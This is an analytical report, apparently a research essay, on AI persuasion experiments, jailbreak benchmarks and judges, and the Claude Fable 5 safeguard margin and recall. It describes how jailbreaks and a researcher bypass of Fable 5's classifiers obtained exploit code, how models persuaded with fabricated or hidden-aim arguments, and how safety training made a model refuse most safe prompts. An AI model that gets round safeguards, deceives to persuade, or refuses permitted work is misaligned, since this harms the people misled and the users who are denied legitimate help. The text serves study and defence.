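| Choosing the reply that another model predicts will persuade best (two open models) | +2.32 | 2.2 points fewer |
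| Training the same open models on successful conversations | +0.26, not statistically significant | 4.9 points more |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | Newer GPT-4o: 62% accurate, against 78% with other instructions |

Giving the model information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, made it only 0.43 points more persuasive on average. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values worked less well than instructions to provide information. The number of factual claims was the best predictor of persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

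The third change in the table shows why comparing texts can miss an increase in persuasiveness. At each turn, the ordinary model wrote at least 12 replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the participant's mind the most. This selection made the system more persuasive, but the ordinary model had written every reply that participants saw, so the distance from a selected reply to the nearest ordinary reply was zero.

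This selection method also raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

The participants in these experiments were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations with a chatbot. When the researchers contacted participants in the first experiment a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect still remained.

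### Are permitted and forbidden persuasion on one scale?

Most changes that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This could mean that honest argument and deception lie on a single scale, with a policy's boundary somewhere along it. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would raise the persuasive effect from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9. The number of factual claims per conversation would rise from 5.6 to 22.1, and the inaccurate share from 16.0% to 29.7%.

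Multiplying these averages gives roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 accurate claims instead of 4.7. These figures show no natural dividing line between permitted and forbidden persuasion, so anyone writing a policy based on accuracy would have to choose a cutoff.

But the false claims were probably not what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than under the ordinary instruction to use facts. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Training on successful conversations improved accuracy without reducing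 persuasion. Accuracy and persuasive power are therefore better treated as separate scales.

The fabrication condition also suggests that accuracy may be an unreliable way to find the boundary. Telling a model to invent evidence is about as clear a case of intended deception as possible, yet it changed the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. A filter based only on the error rate would have trouble distinguishing that model from one that made mistakes while trying to use real facts, though invented evidence might differ from honest mistakes in ways the error rate doesn't capture.

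Accuracy doesn't measure concealment either. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models tried to get people to sign real British petitions. Every persuading model was told not to reveal this aim, while the control group discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. No group talked to a model that was open about its aim, so the experiments can show the effect of hidden persuasion but not how much the hiding contributes. Under the Commission's guidelines, hiding the aim is typical of manipulation, though signing a petition would rarely cause the significant harm that the ban requires.

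Accuracy may vary by degrees, but the legal boundary does not follow it. A completely accurate conversation could still be manipulative, and one with several honest mistakes could be lawful.

### When permitted stories do more harm

Accurate but misleading information has had large effects without chatbots. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) compared posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false with unflagged posts that raised doubts about COVID-19 vaccines.

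The researchers estimated a story's impact by combining how many people saw it with how much it changed a typical viewer's intention to get vaccinated. They measured the change in intention in experiments with 18,725 people, then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to extend the estimates to 13,206 vaccine-related links.

Each view of a flagged post reduced vaccination intentions more, but far fewer people saw one. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that the unflagged sceptical content reduced intentions 46 times as much overall. One *Chicago Tribune* article reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a vaccination and that the authorities were investigating. More than 50 million Facebook users saw it, and it had over six times as many views as all the flagged content combined, according to CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University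 of Minnesota.

A message with a weaker effect on each viewer can have a larger total effect if more people see it. Suppose a forbidden post lowers each viewer's intention by 4 points and reaches one million people, while a permitted story lowers it by 1 point and reaches 200 million. The total reduction is 4 million points for the forbidden post and 200 million for the permitted story, which is 50 times as much.

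According to the website VaccineNation's account of the study, the best predictor of a story's effect was how strongly it implied that vaccines were a health risk. A story can imply this without stating anything false. Readers of the *Tribune* article could infer the causal link themselves, and a fact-checker who examined each statement would find no errors.

The flags did identify content that was more harmful per view, but most of the estimated harm came from permitted content. A perfect classifier for flagged falsehoods would not have reduced that harm. A developer that judges a persuasion safeguard only by how many forbidden outputs it stops could likewise overlook harm from the outputs it permits.

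The comparison has several weaknesses. It measures intentions to vaccinate, not vaccinations, and most of the individual estimates come from a statistical model. Facebook also showed flagged posts to fewer people, so moderation may explain part of the gap. The reach of the permitted stories came largely from mainstream news outlets, whereas a chatbot's answer normally goes to one person. A model that gave the same misleading answer to millions of people could have a similar reach, but Allen and colleagues did not study that.

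### Explaining an event or arguing about it

Part of the boundary shows in the wording of a request, and developers can train models on that part. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila and colleagues tried to teach a model to explain political topics but refuse paired requests for propaganda or targeted persuasion on the same topics.

Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, refused only 9.5% of the harmful political requests. Training it solely to refuse such requests raised the rate to 84.8%. But the model also began refusing many kinds of ordinary questions. On XSTest, which does not test political persuasion, its refusals of safe prompts rose from 2% to 74%.

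In a separate comparison, the researchers added about 5,000 permitted requests to the training data, each the counterpart of a harmful one. They then tested the model on 1,539 pairs it had not trained on.

| Result on the test pairs | Without permitted counterparts | With permitted counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 91.9% | 87.7% |
| Permitted requests refused | 32.9% | 4.2% |

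Wrong refusals fell from 507 to 64, while the number of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse rose from 125 to 189. d′, which measures how well refusals separate safe requests from unsafe ones, rose from about 1.8 to 2.9, so training on both sides of a boundary did more than make the model more willing to answer. Changes to the system prompt had barely changed d′ in Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests.

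The improvement may be smaller in practice. A language model wrote the requests, another judged the refusals, and the test pairs came from the same kind of generator as the training pairs. The researchers had not finished checking for near-duplicates between the training and test pairs. They also did not measure how far apart the two halves of each pair were, so the results do not show whether closer pairs are harder.

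López-Ávila and colleagues also draw a stricter boundary than some developers do. Theirs forbids some requests for persuasive rhetoric, whereas OpenAI would help a person write a persuasive speech. They leave the choice of boundary to whoever deploys the model, and say that a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant might each need their own. An existing safety classifier may not be able to enforce the boundary. For example, the elections category in LlamaGuard-3, a widely used classifier, covers false information about electoral systems and procedures, but not manipulation.

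Anthropic's tests suggest that single requests are easier to judge than whole campaigns. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful election requests, such as attempts to generate misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but about one. In simulated influence operations over several turns, the rates were 94% and 90%.

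The two tests used different tasks, so the longer conversations may have been harder for several reasons. One possible reason is that each step of a campaign can look legitimate on its own, as with the homework tutor's partial answers.

### Should developers track persuasion as a severe risk?

Leading AI developers publish frameworks describing which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they will add if a model acquires them. They have disagreed about whether to include persuasion. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as one of four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats.

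OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025. The three tracked categories are now biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached a "medium" level of persuasion risk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI now tracks a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. The last condition would probably be hard for gradual changes in public opinion to meet.

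One safety researcher, speaking anonymously to Fortune (2025), thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through OpenAI's terms of service and said the risk is hard to evaluate before a model's release. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators.

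Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite that September by adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company said it was building on its research into how AI systems manipulate people. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added further capability levels in some domains.

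The two companies' positions have since moved closer together. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on harmful manipulation. OpenAI said the document sets out how its practices fit new legal requirements, including California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. The company still bases its handling of the most serious risks on the Preparedness Framework.

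Measuring persuasion before release now looks more feasible than the anonymous researcher suggested. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 models in experiments that took about five months. But their score measures how far a model moves opinions, so a model that helps an honest campaign could score the same as one that helps a fraudulent campaign. A developer can learn from the score that misuse would be more effective, but can't use it to identify the misuse.

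Terms of service can cover concealed sponsors, fake accounts and mass distribution, which aren't part of the model's output. But a developer can enforce them only against people who use its service, and often only after the messages have gone out. Neither approach applies to someone who downloads a small open model and trains a second model to choose its most persuasive replies, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 8B.

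## Jailbreak rates compared across kinds of harm

If small edit distances make safeguards easier to get past, jailbreaks should succeed more often for harms whose forbidden outputs are close to permitted ones. No published study appears to test this directly, even for a single kind of harm, but existing jailbreak tests allow an indirect check. The distance between an exploit and a harmless program doesn't depend on which model writes the exploit, so if distance were the main influence on jailbreak rates, a kind of harmful output that is easy to get from one model should be fairly easy to get from others.

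### Eleven hazards, with and without an attack

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* covers eight open-weight language models and eleven kinds of harm, with 24 harmful prompts for each kind. The testers sent all 264 prompts to every model unmodified, then sent versions altered with known jailbreak techniques. An automated judge decided whether each answer was unsafe.

| Hazard | Unsafe answers, unmodified prompts | Unsafe answers, under attack | Change in points |
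|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | +9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | +9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | +11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | +8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | +8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | +1.99 |
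| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | +2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | +7.57 |

Each hazard's rate for unmodified prompts comes from 192 answers, with eight models each answering 24 prompts. Violent crimes had 3 unsafe answers and sexual content had 39, a 13-fold difference. Under attack, the highest rate was about 1.5 times the lowest, and sexual content moved from the highest rate to the middle of the ranking.

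The type of harm therefore predicts how these models respond to plain requests much better than it predicts whether an attack works. Any predictor based on type of harm, including a typical edit distance for each type, can account for a spread of only eight percentage points. The kind of attack and the size of the model had more influence. Average unsafe rates ranged from 12.0% to 35.7% across kinds of attack. Attacks raised the unsafe rate of the three smaller models by about 21 points on average, but lowered it for three of the five larger ones.

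Some rates may have fallen because some models recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused it regardless of the request. Models may also have failed to understand the altered prompts, or the judge may have misread the answers. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

The way the testers chose prompts probably made the hazards look more alike. They kept only prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two of 12 models. For each hazard, they then shortlisted the 75 prompts that had drawn safe answers from the most models, and two reviewers picked 24 of those. This procedure removes prompts that every model refuses and most of those that many models answer. But the same prompts produced a 13-fold difference when sent unmodified, so selection alone can't explain why the rates were so similar under attack.

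Errors by the judge could explain more of it. Suppose a judge passes a share a of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share b of safe ones. If the true unsafe rate is t, the judge reports

b + (1 − a − b)t.

Compared with human labels, the benchmark's judge had error rates of a = 0.164 and b = 0.379, so a true difference of 20 points between two hazards would appear as about 9. The testers say answers to jailbreaks are harder to judge than answers to plain prompts, so judging errors may have reduced the measured differences between hazards more with jailbreaks than with plain prompts.

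These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, however. Even if every answer were safe, the judge would flag 37.9% of them, but the highest rate in the table is 22.66%. The judge must have flagged a smaller share of safe answers in the benchmark than in the human-labelled set, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the table.

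The benchmark can't rank image editing, chemistry, exploit code and persuasion. It covers only text, so it leaves out image editing, and it has no separate hazard category for exploit code or persuasion. Chemistry probably falls mainly under indiscriminate weapons, but the benchmark gives a single rate for all such weapons.

### The same requests to three models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) gives separate figures for exploit code and for some harms related to persuasion. The study tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, using the same two kinds of automated attack on each model. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. The table combines the results for both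 kinds of attack.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Criminal and economic | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Content and cultural | 5.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| Ethical and social | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Physical safety | 4.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Decisions and cognition | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Information and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
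| Privacy | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Intellectual property | 2.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| All categories | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

Cybersecurity had the second-highest jailbreak rate of the ten categories for Opus 4.8 and the lowest for Fable 5. Jailbreak attempts for exploit development succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model. The requests and judges were the same for all three models, so the edit distance between exploits and permitted programs can't explain this difference. Either Anthropic's safeguards or the models themselves must have changed.

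The Fable models were weakest in less technical areas. Attacks on requests about psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1, the highest rate for any of the study's 55 subcategories. Some of these requests concern emotional abuse, so the figure is not a rate for political persuasion. Fable 5 had the highest rate of the three models on misinformation, at 21.7%.

Fable 5's overall advantage came partly from not replying. It gave a non-empty reply to only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, one kind of attack succeeded at similar rates against Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 (10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%). The other kind's success rates still differed widely (3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%).

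Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may have raised Fable 5.1's jailbreak rates. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker, so this does not affect the comparison between them on exploit development.

### Expert hours and attack costs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

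Davies attributed the 30-fold difference between kinds of harm to companies' investment in protecting against a narrow set of requests, which would make it weaker evidence for a predictor based on type of harm. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* supports this explanation by comparing two systems released six months apart. In tests of biological misuse, the older system took ten minutes to jailbreak and the newer one took more than seven hours. Changing the system therefore made at least as much difference as changing the kind of harm had made within one model.

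More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources developers put into them.

AISI also suggests that a category with few benign uses may be easier to defend, since strict safeguards there block little of value. This is related to edit distance, but it concerns how many legitimate requests lie near the boundary rather than how small an edit would cross it. Biological misuse has also received extra safeguards, so the expert times can't separate the two explanations.

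Jailbreaks can take a long time to develop outside biology too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The systems and tests differ, so this doesn't show that the two domains are equally hard to defend.

In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI compared the cost of jailbreaking four models on the same kinds of harm, namely cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It ran the same attacks against each model and estimated how much an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) defines this as a jailbreak that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

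*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a technical report, estimates that finding a universal jailbreak costs $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000. That is at least 240 times the cost for the weakest model in the same domains. The estimates assume an attacker with little expertise, and the gap might be smaller or larger for a skilled one.

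Developers have good reason to work hardest on preventing the harms they consider worst, so severity is hard to separate from effort. If those harms also had the largest edit distances between permitted and forbidden outputs, low jailbreak rates that resulted from developers' effort could be wrongly attributed to distance.

### Predicting which attacks succeed

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether resemblance to harmless material predicts a successful jailbreak, although they scored prompts rather than outputs. They trained a program to estimate, from a model's internal activity, how harmful a prompt is. They then sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, which gave harmful answers to 5% of them when they were worded plainly and 27% when they were in jailbreak form.

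Among the 100 jailbreak prompts, the 27 that succeeded tended to look less harmful than the 73 that failed. A randomly chosen success had a higher harmfulness score than a randomly chosen failure only about 22% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The same pattern appeared among the plain requests and in tests with other models, attacks and judges.

This makes the harmfulness score a poor basis for a filter. With a cutoff meant to block 5% of harmless prompts, the filter stopped 42.5% of the attacks that would have failed anyway but only 14.8% of those that would have succeeded. A second program used the same internal signals but was trained on which attacks had worked, and it ranked successes above failures about 93% of the time. The model's internal activity therefore contains information about whether an attack will work, but how harmful the prompt looks is a misleading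 guide.

These results fit the idea that requests get through when the model misclassifies them as harmless. But the score comes from the model under attack, so it resembles a classifier margin more than an independent measure of distance. It also doesn't measure how close the answer is to a permitted one. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) studied a program that chooses between fixed actions. They found that 13 of 18 successful attacks fell in the 13 cases with the smallest initial margins, but this result also concerns margins rather than distance between outputs.

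Jailbreak detection is also harder when harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. In *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), a detector separated harmful prompts well from ordinary chat requests but less well from JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, probably because many of these are about sensitive subjects and the model processes them more like harmful ones. This result is evidence about classification errors, since the harmless prompts were not jailbreaks.

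A rival approach ignores the type of harm and compares models with one another. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, sent the same m test prompts to a large set of models and computed an embedding of each answer. The distance between models i and k is

D(i, k) = √[ (1/m) Σⱼ |μᵢⱼ − μₖⱼ|² ],

where μᵢⱼ is the average embedding of model i's answers to prompt j. This is also a distance between outputs, but it compares two models' answers to the same prompt instead of a permitted answer with a forbidden one. The researchers predicted a new model's attack success rate from the rates of models that gave similar answers.

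They tested the method on 79 models to see whether it could identify the quarter most susceptible to jailbreaks. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for guessing. With 50 test prompts instead of the full 2,622, similarity between models scored 0.87. Combining similarity with the success rate on those 50 prompts raised the score to 0.94.

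Similarity played a limited role in the higher score, because with 50 prompts the combined method gave 84% of the weight, on average, to the success rate it had measured directly. With a single prompt, direct measurement received only 17% of the weight, so similarity mattered much more. The approach is therefore most useful when a developer can run very few tests.

Answers to harmless prompts predicted susceptibility about as well as answers to a typical category of harmful ones. Helm and colleagues take this as a sign that a model has a general level of resistance to jailbreaks, rather than a separate weakness for each kind of harm. The uneven results for Opus 4.8 and the Fable models may still be consistent with this, because general resistance could account for most of the variation among 79 very different models and leave large differences between three well-defended ones. The method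 can't show whether exploit code is harder to block than persuasion, because it ranks models, not harms.

### Harm in the text and harm that takes further work

A defamatory article can do harm as soon as somebody publishes it, but instructions for a weapon do physical harm only if somebody carries them out. The rules behind *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* treat the content itself as the harm for five hazards: hate, defamation, intellectual property, privacy and sexual content. Separating these from the other hazards is the closest the benchmark comes to measuring how much work remains between getting an output and causing harm with it.

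For unmodified prompts, the unsafe rate averaged 16.3% for those five hazards and 6.8% for the other six. Under attack, the averages rose to 20.5% and 17.1%. Models were more likely to answer a plain request unsafely when little or no work remained, but attacks removed most of that difference. Severity could explain the original difference just as well, because the other six hazards include violent crime, weapons and child sexual exploitation.

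The scoring rules also make it hard to compare the rates with the amount of work an attacker has left to do. The judge gives most answers two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for giving information that helps someone carry it out. For nine of the hazards, a score of 2 on either scale makes an answer unsafe. An answer that endorses an attack but contains no useful information therefore counts the same as one with detailed instructions, although it leaves the attacker with all the work. For privacy and sexual content, only the second score applies.

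A jailbreak success rate can thus overstate the danger by leaving out the work still needed to cause harm, which many models also failed to consider when they refused proofs of concept. Some jailbreaks counted in the rate may also obtain only harmless answers that a developer blocks as a safety margin.

### How the judge affects the rate

The choice of judge can change a jailbreak success rate far more than the type of harm did in the MLCommons results. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight types of attack on three open models with 50 harmful requests. Their simplest judge, keyword matching, counts any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a success. They also used a trained classifier and a language model that checks whether a reply is specific and convincing.

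For one type of attack, keyword matching counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), the classifier counted 94 (62.7%), and the language model counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read one model's 50 final replies to this attack and found that 31 only restated the request, without refusing it or helping the attacker.

No judge was always the strictest. For another type of attack, the classifier counted no successes and the language model counted 56 in 150 (37.3%). A single correction therefore can't convert one judge's rates to another's. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the disagreement alone doesn't show which judge was right, because they had no independent labels for every reply.

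Success rates also depend on how many attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90. Two studies that allow different numbers of attempts could therefore report very different jailbreak rates for two kinds of harm, even if each attempt were equally likely to succeed.

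The number of judges who must agree can change which model ranks higher, even when the answers and judges stay the same. When Franco required one of the five judges to rate an answer as harmful, Opus 4.8 had a higher jailbreak success rate than Fable 5.1 (10.4% against 9.9%). When at least four had to agree, Fable 5.1 had the higher rate (8.2% against 5.8%). The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the reviewed answers as harmful, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%.

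Judges have particular trouble with answers that have some but not all features of a harmful reply. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as harmful only if its content is unsafe, addresses the request and would help someone achieve the harmful goal. It pairs each harmful prompt with four harmful answers and eight harmless ones. The harmless answers include refusals, answers to unrelated requests, repetitions of the prompt, and promises such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after them.

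A judge earned half a point for a prompt if it scored all four harmful answers above every safe response, such as a refusal or a warning. It earned a full point if it also scored them above every irrelevant or useless answer, and three-quarters of a point if the lowest-scoring harmful answer tied with the highest-scoring irrelevant or useless one. The best existing method averaged 0.823, and the best judge based on prompting a language model averaged 0.750.

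Empty promises caused the most persistent errors. One judge gave them an average harmfulness score of 0.961 out of 1, even though it had been told explicitly that such replies were safe. It scored an empty promise to explain how to steal a neighbour's puppy at 1.000, but an answer that described actual methods at only 0.667. The two replies differed by many words, so a small edit distance can't explain the mistake.

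The method that scored 0.823, which was much cruder than a language model, measured what share of the words in a known harmful answer also appeared in the reply. Comparing words can therefore separate harmful answers from refusals and empty promises quite well, if a harmful answer is already available for comparison. But the test did not include harmless replies that were slightly edited versions of harmful ones, and this method would barely separate those from the originals.

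## What narrow gaps cost the developers who defend them

When permitted and forbidden requests are hard to tell apart, a developer can either let some forbidden ones through or block many permitted ones. Anthropic chose to block more when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the drawbacks of that choice over the following months are unusually well documented. Most of the details come from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in how its safeguards looked.

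### A wide margin at launch

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic says only the most skilled security experts can match it at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that check requests and outputs. When a classifier flagged a cyber request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice.

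Anthropic trained the classifiers to distinguish the four categories of cyber use.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
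| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching, analysing logs, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow; any block is probably an error |

The prohibited activities help attackers far more than defenders. But high-risk activities are part of many security professionals' daily work, so blocking them stops legitimate users even when the classifier works as intended. The safety margin also blocks other activities, mostly low-risk but some benign.

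Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 for safe to 1 for dangerous. With a cutoff of 0.5, it misses 50 of 1,000 harmful requests and blocks 1,000 of 100,000 harmless ones. With a cutoff of 0.2, it misses 5 harmful requests and blocks 8,000 harmless ones. Lowering the cutoff therefore catches 45 more harmful requests and blocks 7,000 more harmless ones, or about 156 for each extra catch. The number of extra harmless requests blocked depends on how many real ones score between the two cutoffs, not on the smallest distance between a permitted request and a forbidden one.

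Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than in any previous launch so that it could release the model's other abilities sooner. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards were stricter than ideal but intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that an outside testing firm, Artificial Analysis, saw the model fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general intelligence index. A session can contain many tasks, so the two figures don't conflict.

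An average over all users can also hide a much higher intervention rate for a few. Suppose 300 of 10,000 sessions involve security work, and the classifiers intervene in 240 of those and 160 others. The overall rate is 4%, but the rate for security work is 80%. Varin Khera of the security company SECStrike.ai told SecurityWeek that common terms in defensive work had often triggered the fallback in the company's tests. Khera compared this with a "5% false positive rate", but Anthropic's figure was the share of sessions with any intervention, not the share of harmless requests blocked.

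### From release to recall in four days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding faults, without producing a universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US government officials about a report by its researchers, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw.

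Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw it and did not explain the threat. That evening, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

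On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* gives the same dates for the end of the controls and Fable 5's return.

### Did the bypass reach anything dangerous?

Anthropic argued that the bypass had reached only the safety margin. It distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by what they unblock. A minor one unblocks requests that the developer blocks only as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor.

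Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to less capable models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the single demonstration could reproduce it, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the recall, that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases of leading models.

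The government disagreed about the danger and Anthropic's response. According to Nolan, White House adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Officials described the controls as a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the recall by fixing the problem or pausing access.

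The two sides may have been judging different things. Anthropic judged the output that Amazon obtained, which other models could match. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, even a minor output could be alarming, because it showed that someone had bypassed the safeguards on an unusually capable model. The bypass is more worrying if the same technique could have unblocked something worse. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to the model.

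Nearly 150 security leaders sided with Anthropic and signed an open letter against the restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) also reported, citing several people familiar with Amazon's concerns, that those concerns centred on a jailbreak that let Fable 5 write proofs of concept. The dispute was therefore partly about the same kind of output that divided the experts in CyberDualEval.

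Katie Moussouris, an established expert on disclosing software flaws who runs the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and said the researchers had asked questions that an ordinary defender would ask. Her review was not fully independent, because Anthropic supplied the report. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong", though this is the company's account of their opinion.

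### The price of a 99% block

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more.

By Anthropic's argument, the block added little security. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that in the company's tests could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. A user can therefore still get a similar result unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request. The block does make the bypass less useful as a starting point for reaching Fable 5's stronger abilities.

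Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* argues that the new classifier proved this warning right, since routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work. Moussouris adds that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can use open-weight and foreign models. The post does not measure how much work the classifier disrupted.

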